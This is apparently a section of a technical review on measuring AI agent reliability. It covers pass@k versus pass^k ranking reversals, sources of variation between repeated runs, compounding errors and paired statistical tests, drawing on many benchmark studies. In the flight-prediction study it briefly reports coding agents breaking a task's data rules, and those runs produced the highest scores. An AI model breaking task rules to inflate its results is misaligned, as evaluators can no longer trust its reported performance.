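The reversal is sensitive to these middle values. If the agentic arm had p = 0.72 on the 50 requests instead of 0.6, it would also lead on pass^2, and it would need about 0.89 to lead on pass^5. At 0.9 it would win at k = 5 but lose from k = 6 onwards, because its best tasks still have a lower p than the bounded arm's. A better model could therefore remove a reversal at the values of k that matter in practice, without any code changes in either arm.

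If a programmer extended the bounded arm's coverage to ten more requests at the same p of 0.98, its pass@1 would rise to 63.7%, and it would win on pass@1 and on every pass^k. It would still lose on pass@5, by 65% to 84%, because it could never complete the other 35 requests.

The rule concerns the spread of p, and a bounded arm won't necessarily have the more extreme values. Suppose a fixed pipeline makes five sequential model calls, each of which is right 90% of the time on every request, independently of the others. If one wrong answer spoils the result, p is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 on every request, so the pipeline has a pass@5 of 98.8% and a pass^5 of 7.2%. An agentic arm that always completed the same 59 requests in 100 and never completed the rest would have almost the same pass@1 but score 59% on both measures. Here the bounded arm has the better best case and the agentic arm is more repeatable.

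### Rankings that flip on 507 business tasks

A large gap between pass@k and pass^k does not by itself mean that rankings change. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models three times each on 97 industrial data analysis tasks in which an agent has to stop or change course if an intermediate check fails. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Those ranges are possible even if the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

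A larger test produced clear reversals. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in Thinkingbox, a simulated business environment. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. A model talks to a simulated user, consults a written policy and calls tools that change a database. A trial passes only if the final database exactly matches the expected one. In 30 of the tasks, the final message must also meet a requirement such as not revealing confidential information. All the models had the same prompts, tools and simulated user.

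The table shows the six models with the highest pass@1. The last two columns count the tasks each model passed in all 20 trials and the tasks it passed in none.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Passed 20 of 20 | Passed 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
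| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, ranks first on pass@20 and sixth on pass^20. Of the 15 pairs among these six models, 11 change order between pass@20 and pass^20.

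Most of the published pass^20 figures are too high because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimator. They preferred it to the unbiased estimator, which gives zero to any task with fewer than k passes and so separates models poorly on hard tasks. The unbiased estimate here is the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials. It is 13.4% for Kimi-K3, against a published 17.6%, and 45.6% for Astra, against 46.9%. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 already equals its share, 241 out of 507, so it seems to have been calculated differently. The counts in the table avoid this inconsistency and rank the six models in the same order as the published pass^20.

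Astra and Kimi-K3 are the closest real example of two arms with equal pass@1. Their pass@1 scores differ by less than one point, well within the margin of error, but their scores differ by 23 points on pass@20 and 29 on pass^20. The 95% confidence intervals on those two measures are far apart. Astra passed some trials and failed others on 129 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on 408.

The choice between Astra and Kimi-K3 can depend on the measure even when a deployer allows only one retry. Li and colleagues report a standard error across tasks for each model, which implies that the observed per-task pass rates have a standard deviation of about 46 points for Astra and 35 for Kimi-K3. Correcting for the noise from having only 20 trials gives Astra a pass^2 (the chance that both of two trials succeed) of about 55% and a pass@2 (the chance that at least one succeeds) of about 62%. For Kimi-K3, the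 two are about 44% and 70%.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the exception that appears beyond k = 2. Sonnet trails Sol by about three points on pass@1 but leads on both pass@20 and pass^20. This may be chance, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap on all three measures.

A model that passes or fails a task 20 times in a row doesn't necessarily have a p of exactly 1 or 0. With p = 0.95 it would still pass all 20 trials 36% of the time, and with p = 0.05 it would fail all 20 just as often. Li and colleagues also score system and connection errors as failed trials. If one trial in a hundred failed this way, a model that never made a mistake would still lose about 18% of its perfect tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). That would hardly affect pass@1 or pass@20, but it could change the order on pass^20 if some models' servers were less dependable than others'. Such faults alone are unlikely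 to explain a difference as large as the one between Astra and Kimi-K3, since Kimi-K3 would need to lose more than two thirds of its perfect tasks to them, but they could explain a difference of 20 tasks, like the one between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rankings that flip with three runs

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found reversals at k = 3. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or summarizing access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version gives complete instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The team ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and respects the intended constraints, including any the instructions left out.

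| Comparison | Mean success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| Complete instructions: GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| Incomplete instructions: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| Incomplete instructions: GLM-5.3 | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| Incomplete instructions: Codex harness | 22.2% | 36.1% | 9.7% |
| Incomplete instructions: NullClaw harness | 19.9% | 28.1% | 12.1% |

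Each model's row is an average over the four harnesses, and each harness's row is an average over the five models. "Incomplete instructions" is the average over the six altered versions.

With complete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are two points apart on mean success, which is pass@1 averaged over the harnesses. But DeepSeek leads by 5.7 points on pass@3, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 12.5 on pass^3. Each model ran three times on each of 192 combinations of task and harness. DeepSeek had mixed results in 44 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 9. This is the same pattern as with Kimi-K3 and Astra, but with a much smaller k and different tasks.

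The reversal between DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence. GLM's lead on pass^3 is 1.3 points, or about 15 of 1,152 combinations drawn from only 48 tasks. The order also varies across the altered versions. When only the goal is ambiguous, GLM leads slightly on pass@3 (52.6% against 51.6%) and DeepSeek leads on pass^3 (15.1% against 11.5%), the opposite of the overall result.

The harness comparison is more relevant to how to configure a model, since both rows average over the same five models. Codex beats NullClaw by 8 points on pass@3 but loses by 2.4 points on pass^3. NullClaw's deficit on pass@3 may come partly from its agents stopping to ask the user a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other harnesses. Nobody answered the questions, and in each version of the task, at least 83% of the runs that included one failed.

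The model decides what to do next in all four of these harnesses and in Thinkingbox, so neither study has a bounded arm. The studies show that rankings can flip, but they can't show whether giving a model more autonomy is a cause. They also show that extreme values of p don't require a bounded design. Astra chose its own steps on Thinkingbox, yet it always passed many tasks and never passed many others, much like the bounded arm in the constructed example. Kimi-K3, with the same prompts and tools, had mixed results on most tasks. If a developer compared an agentic arm running Kimi-K3 with a bounded arm running Astra, the bounded arm could easily win on pass^k and lose on pass@k because of the models alone.

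## Why do repeated runs of one configuration differ?

On the previous section's simulated business tasks, Kimi-K3 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 408 of 507 tasks, with the same prompts, tools and starting data each time. One cause is that the model draws each fragment of text at random, but runs still differ when developers turn the random draws off. A run can also go wrong because the instructions were unclear or a screen looked slightly different, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

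### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. An agent edits the code, and a trial passes if the automated tests pass. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses. The researchers wrote the first, a minimal harness called nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training.

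Each of the six combinations ran at the model developers' recommended temperature and at temperature 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. This gave 12 settings, each run ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. The table gives the mean score of the ten runs and their standard deviation in points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
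| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

In each setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature, so a developer who ran it once could have reported either figure. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a published gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise, and recommend using a power calculation to choose the number of runs.

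Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations, and in four it was higher. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the increases could be chance. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one harness and 15 points lower in the other, while Devstral-2 scored about the same either way.

The repeated runs also give pass@5 and pass^5. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 37.4 points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points.

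The paper's headline figure of 24.9 points is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in any of the 12 settings, and comes from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper also describes it as a gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but both of the gaps just given are larger. Adding 24.9 to that setting's pass@1 of 35.4% gives a pass@5 of about 60%, so the model did slightly worse with five attempts in R2E-Gym than with one in nano-agent. R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per run and nano-agent allowed 500, but nobody tested whether that explains the difference.

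### How two runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task and recorded the first token (a fragment of text that the model produces) at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of the run. After that, the model is continuing a different text in each run, so the probabilities of its later words and tool calls also change.

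Temperature 0 delays the first difference but doesn't prevent it, because computers round as they add, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. A server that handles many requests at once may split the arithmetic differently from one moment to the next, which changes the last digits of the token scores. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such swap through a task from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to let programmers loop directly over Django's Paginator class, which splits a long list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place,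 broke the file's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, found the right place and passed.

The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the mechanism, so it can't show how often an early difference decides the outcome. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, including pairs in which both runs pass. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, but they did not compare tasks by length. Their two harnesses kept the complete history of each run. Many production systems summarize it along the way, which could add variation.

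*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) studied repeated runs by clinical agents and found that the median first difference between runs was at the first action in three of four settings. Some of the variation had nothing to do with clinical judgement. In three groups of five runs, the agent placed a referral in four runs, but in the fifth it wrote a request that the software couldn't read, then made the same mistake when it retried.

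Letting the model make fewer decisions can reduce this variation. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a security scanner that uses language models. Its customers got different numbers of findings when they scanned unchanged code repeatedly. If a run contains L sampled decisions, and two runs agree on any one of them with probability at most κ, then two independent runs agree on all of them with probability at most κ^L. With κ = 0.95 and 30 decisions, this upper bound is 21%. The paper concludes that moving decisions out of the model reduces variation far more than lowering the temperature does.

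Halving the number of decisions from 30 to 15 raises the limit κ^L to 46%, and halving the chance of disagreement per decision from 5% to 2.5% raises it to 47%. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that removing decisions works better than lowering the temperature. That depends on how much a lower temperature reduces disagreement, and the results at temperature 0 suggest that a good deal remains. A bounded configuration removes decisions by design. Two runs can also disagree on many decisions and both pass, so κ^L limits how often runs behave identically but does not predict pass^k.

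### Small errors over many steps

A simplified model shows why the number of steps matters for success as well. Suppose a task needs N steps, each step is right with probability q independently of the others, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The per-task success probability is then:

p = q^N

If each step succeeds independently with probability q = 0.98, a thirty-step run succeeds with probability p = 0.55 and a five-step run with probability 0.90. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the effective q rises to 0.99 and the thirty-step run succeeds with probability 0.74.

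The table applies this to a long agent loop and a short fixed flow built on the same model. The last row assumes that the flow's five steps cover only 60 of every 100 tasks and that it always fails the other 40.

| Configuration | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty steps, no repair | 54.5% | 90.6% | 16.2% |
| Thirty steps, half the slips repaired | 74.0% | 98.2% | 40.5% |
| Five steps | 90.4% | 99.9% | 73.9% |
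| Five steps, covering 60 tasks in 100 | 54.2% | 59.9% | 44.3% |

If the short flow covers every task, it wins on all three measures, so compounding errors alone cannot reverse the ranking. The ranking does reverse in the last row, where the flow almost ties with the unrepaired loop on pass@1, loses by 31 points on pass@3 and wins by 28 points on pass^3. This reversal requires both compounding errors in the loop and tasks that the flow doesn't cover.

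The loop can also make up for its length by repairing errors. It has six times as many steps as the flow, so under this model it would match the flow's 90% if it repaired five of every six errors.

Better models narrow the difference. A task of N steps, each completed with accuracy q, has a success rate of s when N = ln(s) / ln(q). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to show how quickly the feasible length of a task grows with accuracy per step. An agent's success rate falls to about 50% after 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99%, and 138 steps at 99.5%. If q were 0.998, thirty steps would succeed 94% of the time and five steps 99%, so the loop's deficit would shrink from 36 points to 5.

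### Where the steps are not independent

Agents' errors tend to come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which labelled individual steps in agents' runs, found that in software engineering tasks, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. For agents operating a computer through its screen, the rates were 58.1% and 5.3%.

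If the software engineering rates held throughout a run, the long-run share of wrong steps would be about 4.8%. An agent would complete thirty steps without a mistake 23% of the time if those errors were independent, but 40% of the time with clustering, because the errors would fall in fewer runs. The q^N formula therefore underestimates the chance of an error-free run when q is the overall share of correct steps.

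Clustering also makes a mistake harder to escape. In the same study, language models judged that 69.5% of the runs containing a mistake never recovered to solve the task. If that rate applied to each mistake in the thirty-step example, p would be about 0.66, between its values when no mistakes are repaired and when half are.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It describes runs as either going fine or derailing badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which will happen.

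*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with three states. In each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03. A run that contains an error recovers with probability r, fails for good with probability 0.05, and otherwise carries the error forward. Such a run eventually recovers from the error with probability r / (r + 0.05), which is 50% for r = 0.05 and 90% for r = 0.45, so a good check after each step could help more than a small gain in accuracy. The paper warns that the evidence on clustering is mostly observational. Hard tasks cause more errors throughout a run, which would make errors seem to cause one another even if they didn't.

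*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 segments of work with software interfaces, and on each segment alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments. Multiplying that rate across 20 segments predicts a pass rate of about 35% for the full chain, but the model passed 72.7%. Pooled over the agents tested, prediction and result agreed at about 84% for chains of two segments and were 33 points apart for chains of 20. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain has to get only the final segment and certain earlier checks right, while a segment tested alone has to satisfy all its own checks. The comparison therefore overstates how well agents hold up over a long run.

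A single mistake can also fail several checks at once. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in business web applications, and the best model fully completed only 3.8% of them. They explain the low figure with the same formula, by which 12 checkpoints at 95% each would all pass only 54% of the time. But one of their own cases doesn't fit the independence assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client company as an individual customer, which failed a check on the customer record worth 1 point of 33. Four later checks on invoices, a payment and the balance depended on finding the company and failed too, so the error cost 10 points. Every model also passed late checkpoints less often than early ones, so q isn't constant over a task either.

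Given these results, q^N is a poor way to predict either arm's success from its step count, because success also varies with the chance that an error goes unnoticed and the number of later steps that depend on it.

### Fixed pipelines vary too

Even a short flow can give different results on repeated runs because it contains model calls. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) tests a fixed pipeline that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Its developers removed one late component at a time and reran the pipeline on 624 patients. None of the removed components could affect the ranking, but the score still moved by up to 2.4 points because the component that ranks the diagnoses was rerun each time at temperature 0.3. Between the full pipeline and one of the reduced versions, the top diagnosis changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse for 57 patients (9%). The average score changed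 much less because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

*MemCode* (2026), a pipeline that stores and retrieves information from long conversations, varied less. With every model call at temperature 0, its scores on 1,540 questions stayed within 0.84 points of one another across six runs. These differences came partly from the automatic judge, which sometimes changed its verdict on borderline answers. The two pipelines do different work from the coding agents above, so their smaller or similar spreads aren't evidence that a fixed order of steps makes a system more consistent.

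### Removing one source of variation at a time

To find out which sources of variation matter, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, changed them one by one on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. Before any changes, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

The researchers first made three smaller models deterministic by setting the temperature to 0 and using inference software whose rounding doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling. In a second version, they also had each model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then gave it the same plan in every run. The table shows pass^3.

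| Model | Ordinary sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic, with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding raised pass^3 for two models and lowered it for Qwen. This makes sense if it pushes each task towards always passing or always failing, since pass^3 then depends on how many tasks go each way. Qwen's pass@1 also fell, from 32.9% to 29.3%, so more of its tasks moved towards failing. Adding a fixed plan reversed most of Qwen's loss and most of UI-TARS's gain. The plan was only text in the prompt, and the model still chose every click, so the experiment doesn't test a bounded configuration.

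Even the deterministic agents gave different results across repeated runs. OpenCUA's pass@1 was 25.9% and its pass^3 was 18.0%, and the environment is the likely source of the remaining variation. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop in a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was within the range of chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

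Clearer instructions had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counts as success, and pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. They took the missing details from the scripts that grade the tasks, so the gains probably exceed what a user could achieve by writing more carefully. Pass^3 rose faster than pass@1 for GPT-5 and Claude, so the clearer instructions made those two agents steadier as well as more accurate, but it rose more slowly than pass@1 for Kimi.

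Letting the agents retry up to five times, with a simulated user explaining what was wrong, raised pass^3 to between 63% and 71% for all three models. These figures are not comparable with the others because each run could include several attempts, and each retry needed a reliable signal that the previous attempt had failed.

Plans based on earlier runs worked better than plans written in advance, though not for every model. The researchers ran each clarified task several times, extracted a plan from the successes and failures, and repeated this once. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. This method also relied on knowing which earlier runs had passed.

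### Which tool, and with what arguments

Repeated runs of an agent can differ in which tools it calls or in the details it passes to them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, separated the two by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.0.

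Between runs, the similarity of tool sequences averaged 0.87, on the same edit-distance scale as sequential trajectory consistency, and the similarity of arguments averaged 0.69. The argument score counts a step as a complete mismatch when two runs call different tools, so it includes some of the variation in tool order and overstates how much more the arguments varied than the tool sequences. Argument similarity was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks and 0.72 on the others, which agrees with the OSWorld results on unclear instructions.

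Combinations of model and task whose runs used similar tool sequences (a similarity of at least 0.90) were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument similarity had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan infers that variation in arguments is harmless, since, for example, "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact.

That conclusion may not carry over to the airline. In the original τ-bench results, wrong arguments or wrong information accounted for more than half of the failures attributed to the agent, and a wrong flight number changes the wrong booking. Yagubyan's grading also requires the agent to call certain tools, so part of the link between tool order and correctness comes from the grading itself. He found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, but even his hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so few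 had room to diverge later.

### One task, 52 runs per configuration

Repeating one task many times shows the whole distribution of results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program for predicting late flight departures and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148. They tested three agent harnesses on each of two models and ran each of the six configurations 52 times.

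Excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the average scores of the six configurations spanned 0.0095. The median standard deviation between runs of one configuration was larger, at 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared configurations on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Retraining a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases they checked, so nearly all the spread between runs came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

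Within a configuration, runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This doesn't necessarily mean that more time would improve a poor run, because an agent may run longer when its search is already going well.

Choosing the best rule-abiding program from just three attempts, using data the agents were allowed to see, raised the median score by 0.0081. Checking for rule violations first was essential because ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores. On flights from the following year, the gain was only 0.0022.

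The study tested six agentic configurations on a single task, so the size of the spread may differ elsewhere. The score was also continuous, so the pass rate would depend on where the pass mark was set. With the same spread, about half of runs would pass if the mark were near the middle of the distribution, and nearly all would pass if it were well below the middle.

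## How should two configurations be compared on the same tasks?

Scores vary between runs of the same configuration, and success varies even more between easy and hard tasks. An analyst comparing two configurations has to separate the effect of how they are designed from both kinds of variation. The usual method is a *paired design*, in which both configurations attempt the same tasks and the analyst calculates the difference between their results on each task.

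### Why the same tasks help

Some bookings are hard for any configuration, because the customer is vague or the policy is obscure. If each arm gets its own sample of tasks, one arm may draw more of the hard ones and score lower for a reason that has nothing to do with its design. If both arms attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of its effect. Writing A and B for the two arms' results on a task:

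variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the arms tend to pass and fail the same tasks. With separate samples it is zero, so the difference between two scores near 60% on 100 tasks each had a standard error of 6.9 points in the first section. With shared tasks, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance.

An agentic and a bounded arm may have fewer hard tasks in common than two agentic arms do. The bounded arm fails on requests that its procedure doesn't cover, and the agentic arm may fail on long conversations. If the arms mostly fail on different tasks, the covariance is negative and the difference is noisier than with separate samples. The paired formula is still correct, because the unpaired one would understate the uncertainty.

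### Five trials of 100 tasks are not 500 observations

Suppose the agentic arm always passes 12 tasks that the bounded arm always fails, the bounded arm always passes 6 that the agentic arm always fails, and the arms agree on the other 82. If each of the 18 tasks were equally likely to favour either arm, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur 24% of the time. If every task is run five times, the split becomes 60 to 30, and an analyst who treats these as 90 independent results would calculate a probability of about 0.2%. The extra trials show that the 18 results are stable, but they give no information about how 18 new tasks on which the arms differ would split.

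Most tasks are less extreme, so repeated trials add some information. Suppose a configuration has p = 0.3 on half the tasks and p = 0.9 on the other half. With 100 tasks and five trials each, its pass@1 has a standard error of 3.5 points. The formula for 500 independent observations gives 2.2, and a "95%" interval based on that would contain the true value only about 78% of the time. The 500 trials give as precise an estimate as 200 tasks tried once each. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error would stay at 3.0 points, because the 100 tasks are themselves a sample.

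*When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) calculates how often confidence intervals miss the true value when an analyst treats dependent observations as independent. Its example is a leaderboard where every pair of entries is compared, so each entry appears in many pairs. In a simple model with 40 entries and 780 pairs, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 31% of the time. With 160 entries and 12,720 pairs, they contained it 16% of the time. Coverage returned to 95% when Huang made the pairs independent and changed nothing else.

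The right unit of analysis also depends on whether the tasks are fixed or sampled, a distinction Huang makes. If the question is only about the 100 tasks in the example with 12 and 6 tasks, the agentic arm is better. For a prediction about next month's bookings, the 100 tasks are a sample, and the task is the unit of analysis.

The analysis therefore averages each configuration's trials within each task, subtracts one average from the other, and uses the 100 differences as its data. When tasks come in families, the family is the safer unit of analysis. AM-Bench, for example, has seven versions of each of 48 tasks, which gives 48 units rather than 336.

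Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, followed this rule when testing memory systems for coding agents on 60 tasks with three runs each. One system passed 95 of 180 runs and the other passed 89. Singh's test, clustered by task, gave p = 0.518. A standard test that treats the runs as two independent samples of 180 would give about 0.53. Ignoring the pairing usually makes that test's standard error too large, and counting repeated runs as independent makes it too small. These errors seem to have roughly cancelled here, but they won't always.

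### One case, several tests

In this hypothetical example, a bounded configuration and an agentic one each attempt the same 100 booking tasks five times. The table shows how many tasks each configuration passed in all five trials.

| | Agentic passed all five | Agentic failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded passed all five | 40 | 18 |
| Bounded failed at least once | 6 | 36 |

The bounded arm passed every trial on 58 tasks, and the agentic arm did so on 46. With five trials per task, dividing each count by the total number of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of that arm's pass^5.

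*McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which the arms disagree. With b tasks favouring one arm and c favouring the other:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6.0

This gives p ≈ 0.014, but the formula is an approximation, and with only 24 disagreements an exact test is better. If the arms were equally reliable, each of the 24 tasks would be equally likely to favor either arm, and a split of 18 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur 2.3% of the time. An unpaired test of 58% against 46% gives p ≈ 0.09 because it treats the tasks as two separate samples. By the variance formula, pairing cuts the standard error of the 12-point difference from 7.0 to about 4.8 points.

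McNemar's test ignores everything except whether an arm passed all its trials. An arm that passes four times out of five counts the same as one that never passes. To see what that hides, suppose the pass counts behind the table were these:

| Tasks | Bounded passes out of 5 | Agentic passes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 |

The bounded arm passed 290 of its 500 trials (58.0%), and the agentic arm passed 338 (67.6%). The agentic arm has the higher pass@1, even though it passes every trial of a task less often.

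The *paired interval* shows how precise that 9.6-point lead is. The agentic arm's pass rate minus the bounded arm's is −0.2 on 18 tasks, 1 on 6 tasks, 0.6 on 12 tasks and 0 on the rest. These 100 differences have a mean of 0.096 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so the standard error is 0.32/√100 = 0.032. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean gives an interval from 3.3 to 15.9 points. This method uses the size of every difference. It assumes that the mean difference is roughly normally distributed, which can fail when there are few tasks or when a few have very large differences.

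The *bootstrap* does not rely on the normal assumption. The analyst draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps its results from both arms, which preserves the pairing. The analyst computes the difference between the arms on the new sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the ends of the 95% interval. The same procedure works for pass@k, pass^k, median cost or any other summary. It still needs enough tasks to represent the ones outside the test, and resampling individual trials instead of tasks would repeat the error described in the previous subsection.

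A *permutation test* gives a p-value. If the two designs made no difference, swapping the labels "agentic" and "bounded" on any task would only change the sign of its difference. The analyst therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Here that happens in about 0.35% of all possible flips, so p ≈ 0.004. The test does not assume a particular shape for the distribution of the differences, but on its own it does not measure the size of the effect. For the all-five outcomes, it is identical to the exact McNemar's test and gives p = 0.023.

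The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* replaces the size of each difference with its rank. It drops the 64 tasks with no difference and ranks the other 36 from smallest difference to largest. The 18 tasks that favour the bounded arm all differ by one pass, so they share the lowest ranks. The ranks add up to 495 for tasks favouring the agentic arm and 171 for those favouring the bounded arm, giving p ≈ 0.009. Ranking limits the influence of a few extreme tasks, but it discards how extreme they were. It also treats a rise from zero passes to one the same as a rise from four to five, though only the second produces a task that passes every time.

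In one experiment, McNemar's test significantly favours the bounded arm, while the other tests significantly favour the agentic arm. These results are compatible because McNemar's test here compares repeat success and the others compare average success. The tests can also disagree on real data. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified their computer-use tasks, Claude's gain was significant under McNemar's test but not Wilcoxon's, while Kimi's was significant under Wilcoxon's but not McNemar's.

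### A coding agent with fewer tools

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) used a paired design to compare three sets of tools in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One arm had the default tools, another had a command line and read-only browsing tools, and the third had only execute_code, which runs Python and shell scripts. Each arm attempted the same 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench bug fixes three times. All three arms are agentic because the model still chooses its own steps.

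Yang and colleagues averaged the three runs of each task and analysed the differences between arms. The table compares execute_code with the cheaper of the two other arms. A negative cost difference means execute_code was cheaper.

| Tasks and agent | Pass rate difference | p | Cost difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | 0.74 | −24.6% | below 0.001 |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 points | 0.10 | −6.7% | 0.25 |
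| Bug fixes, Claude Code | −1.7 points | 0.47 | +14.4% | 0.12 |
| Bug fixes, Codex | +0.3 points | 0.70 | −19.9% | below 0.001 |

Pairing reportedly turned several results from non-significant to significant. These must be differences in cost or token use, since no pass-rate difference is significant even with pairing. The cost of a bug fix varies widely between tasks, and pairing removes that variation when an expensive task is expensive for every configuration.

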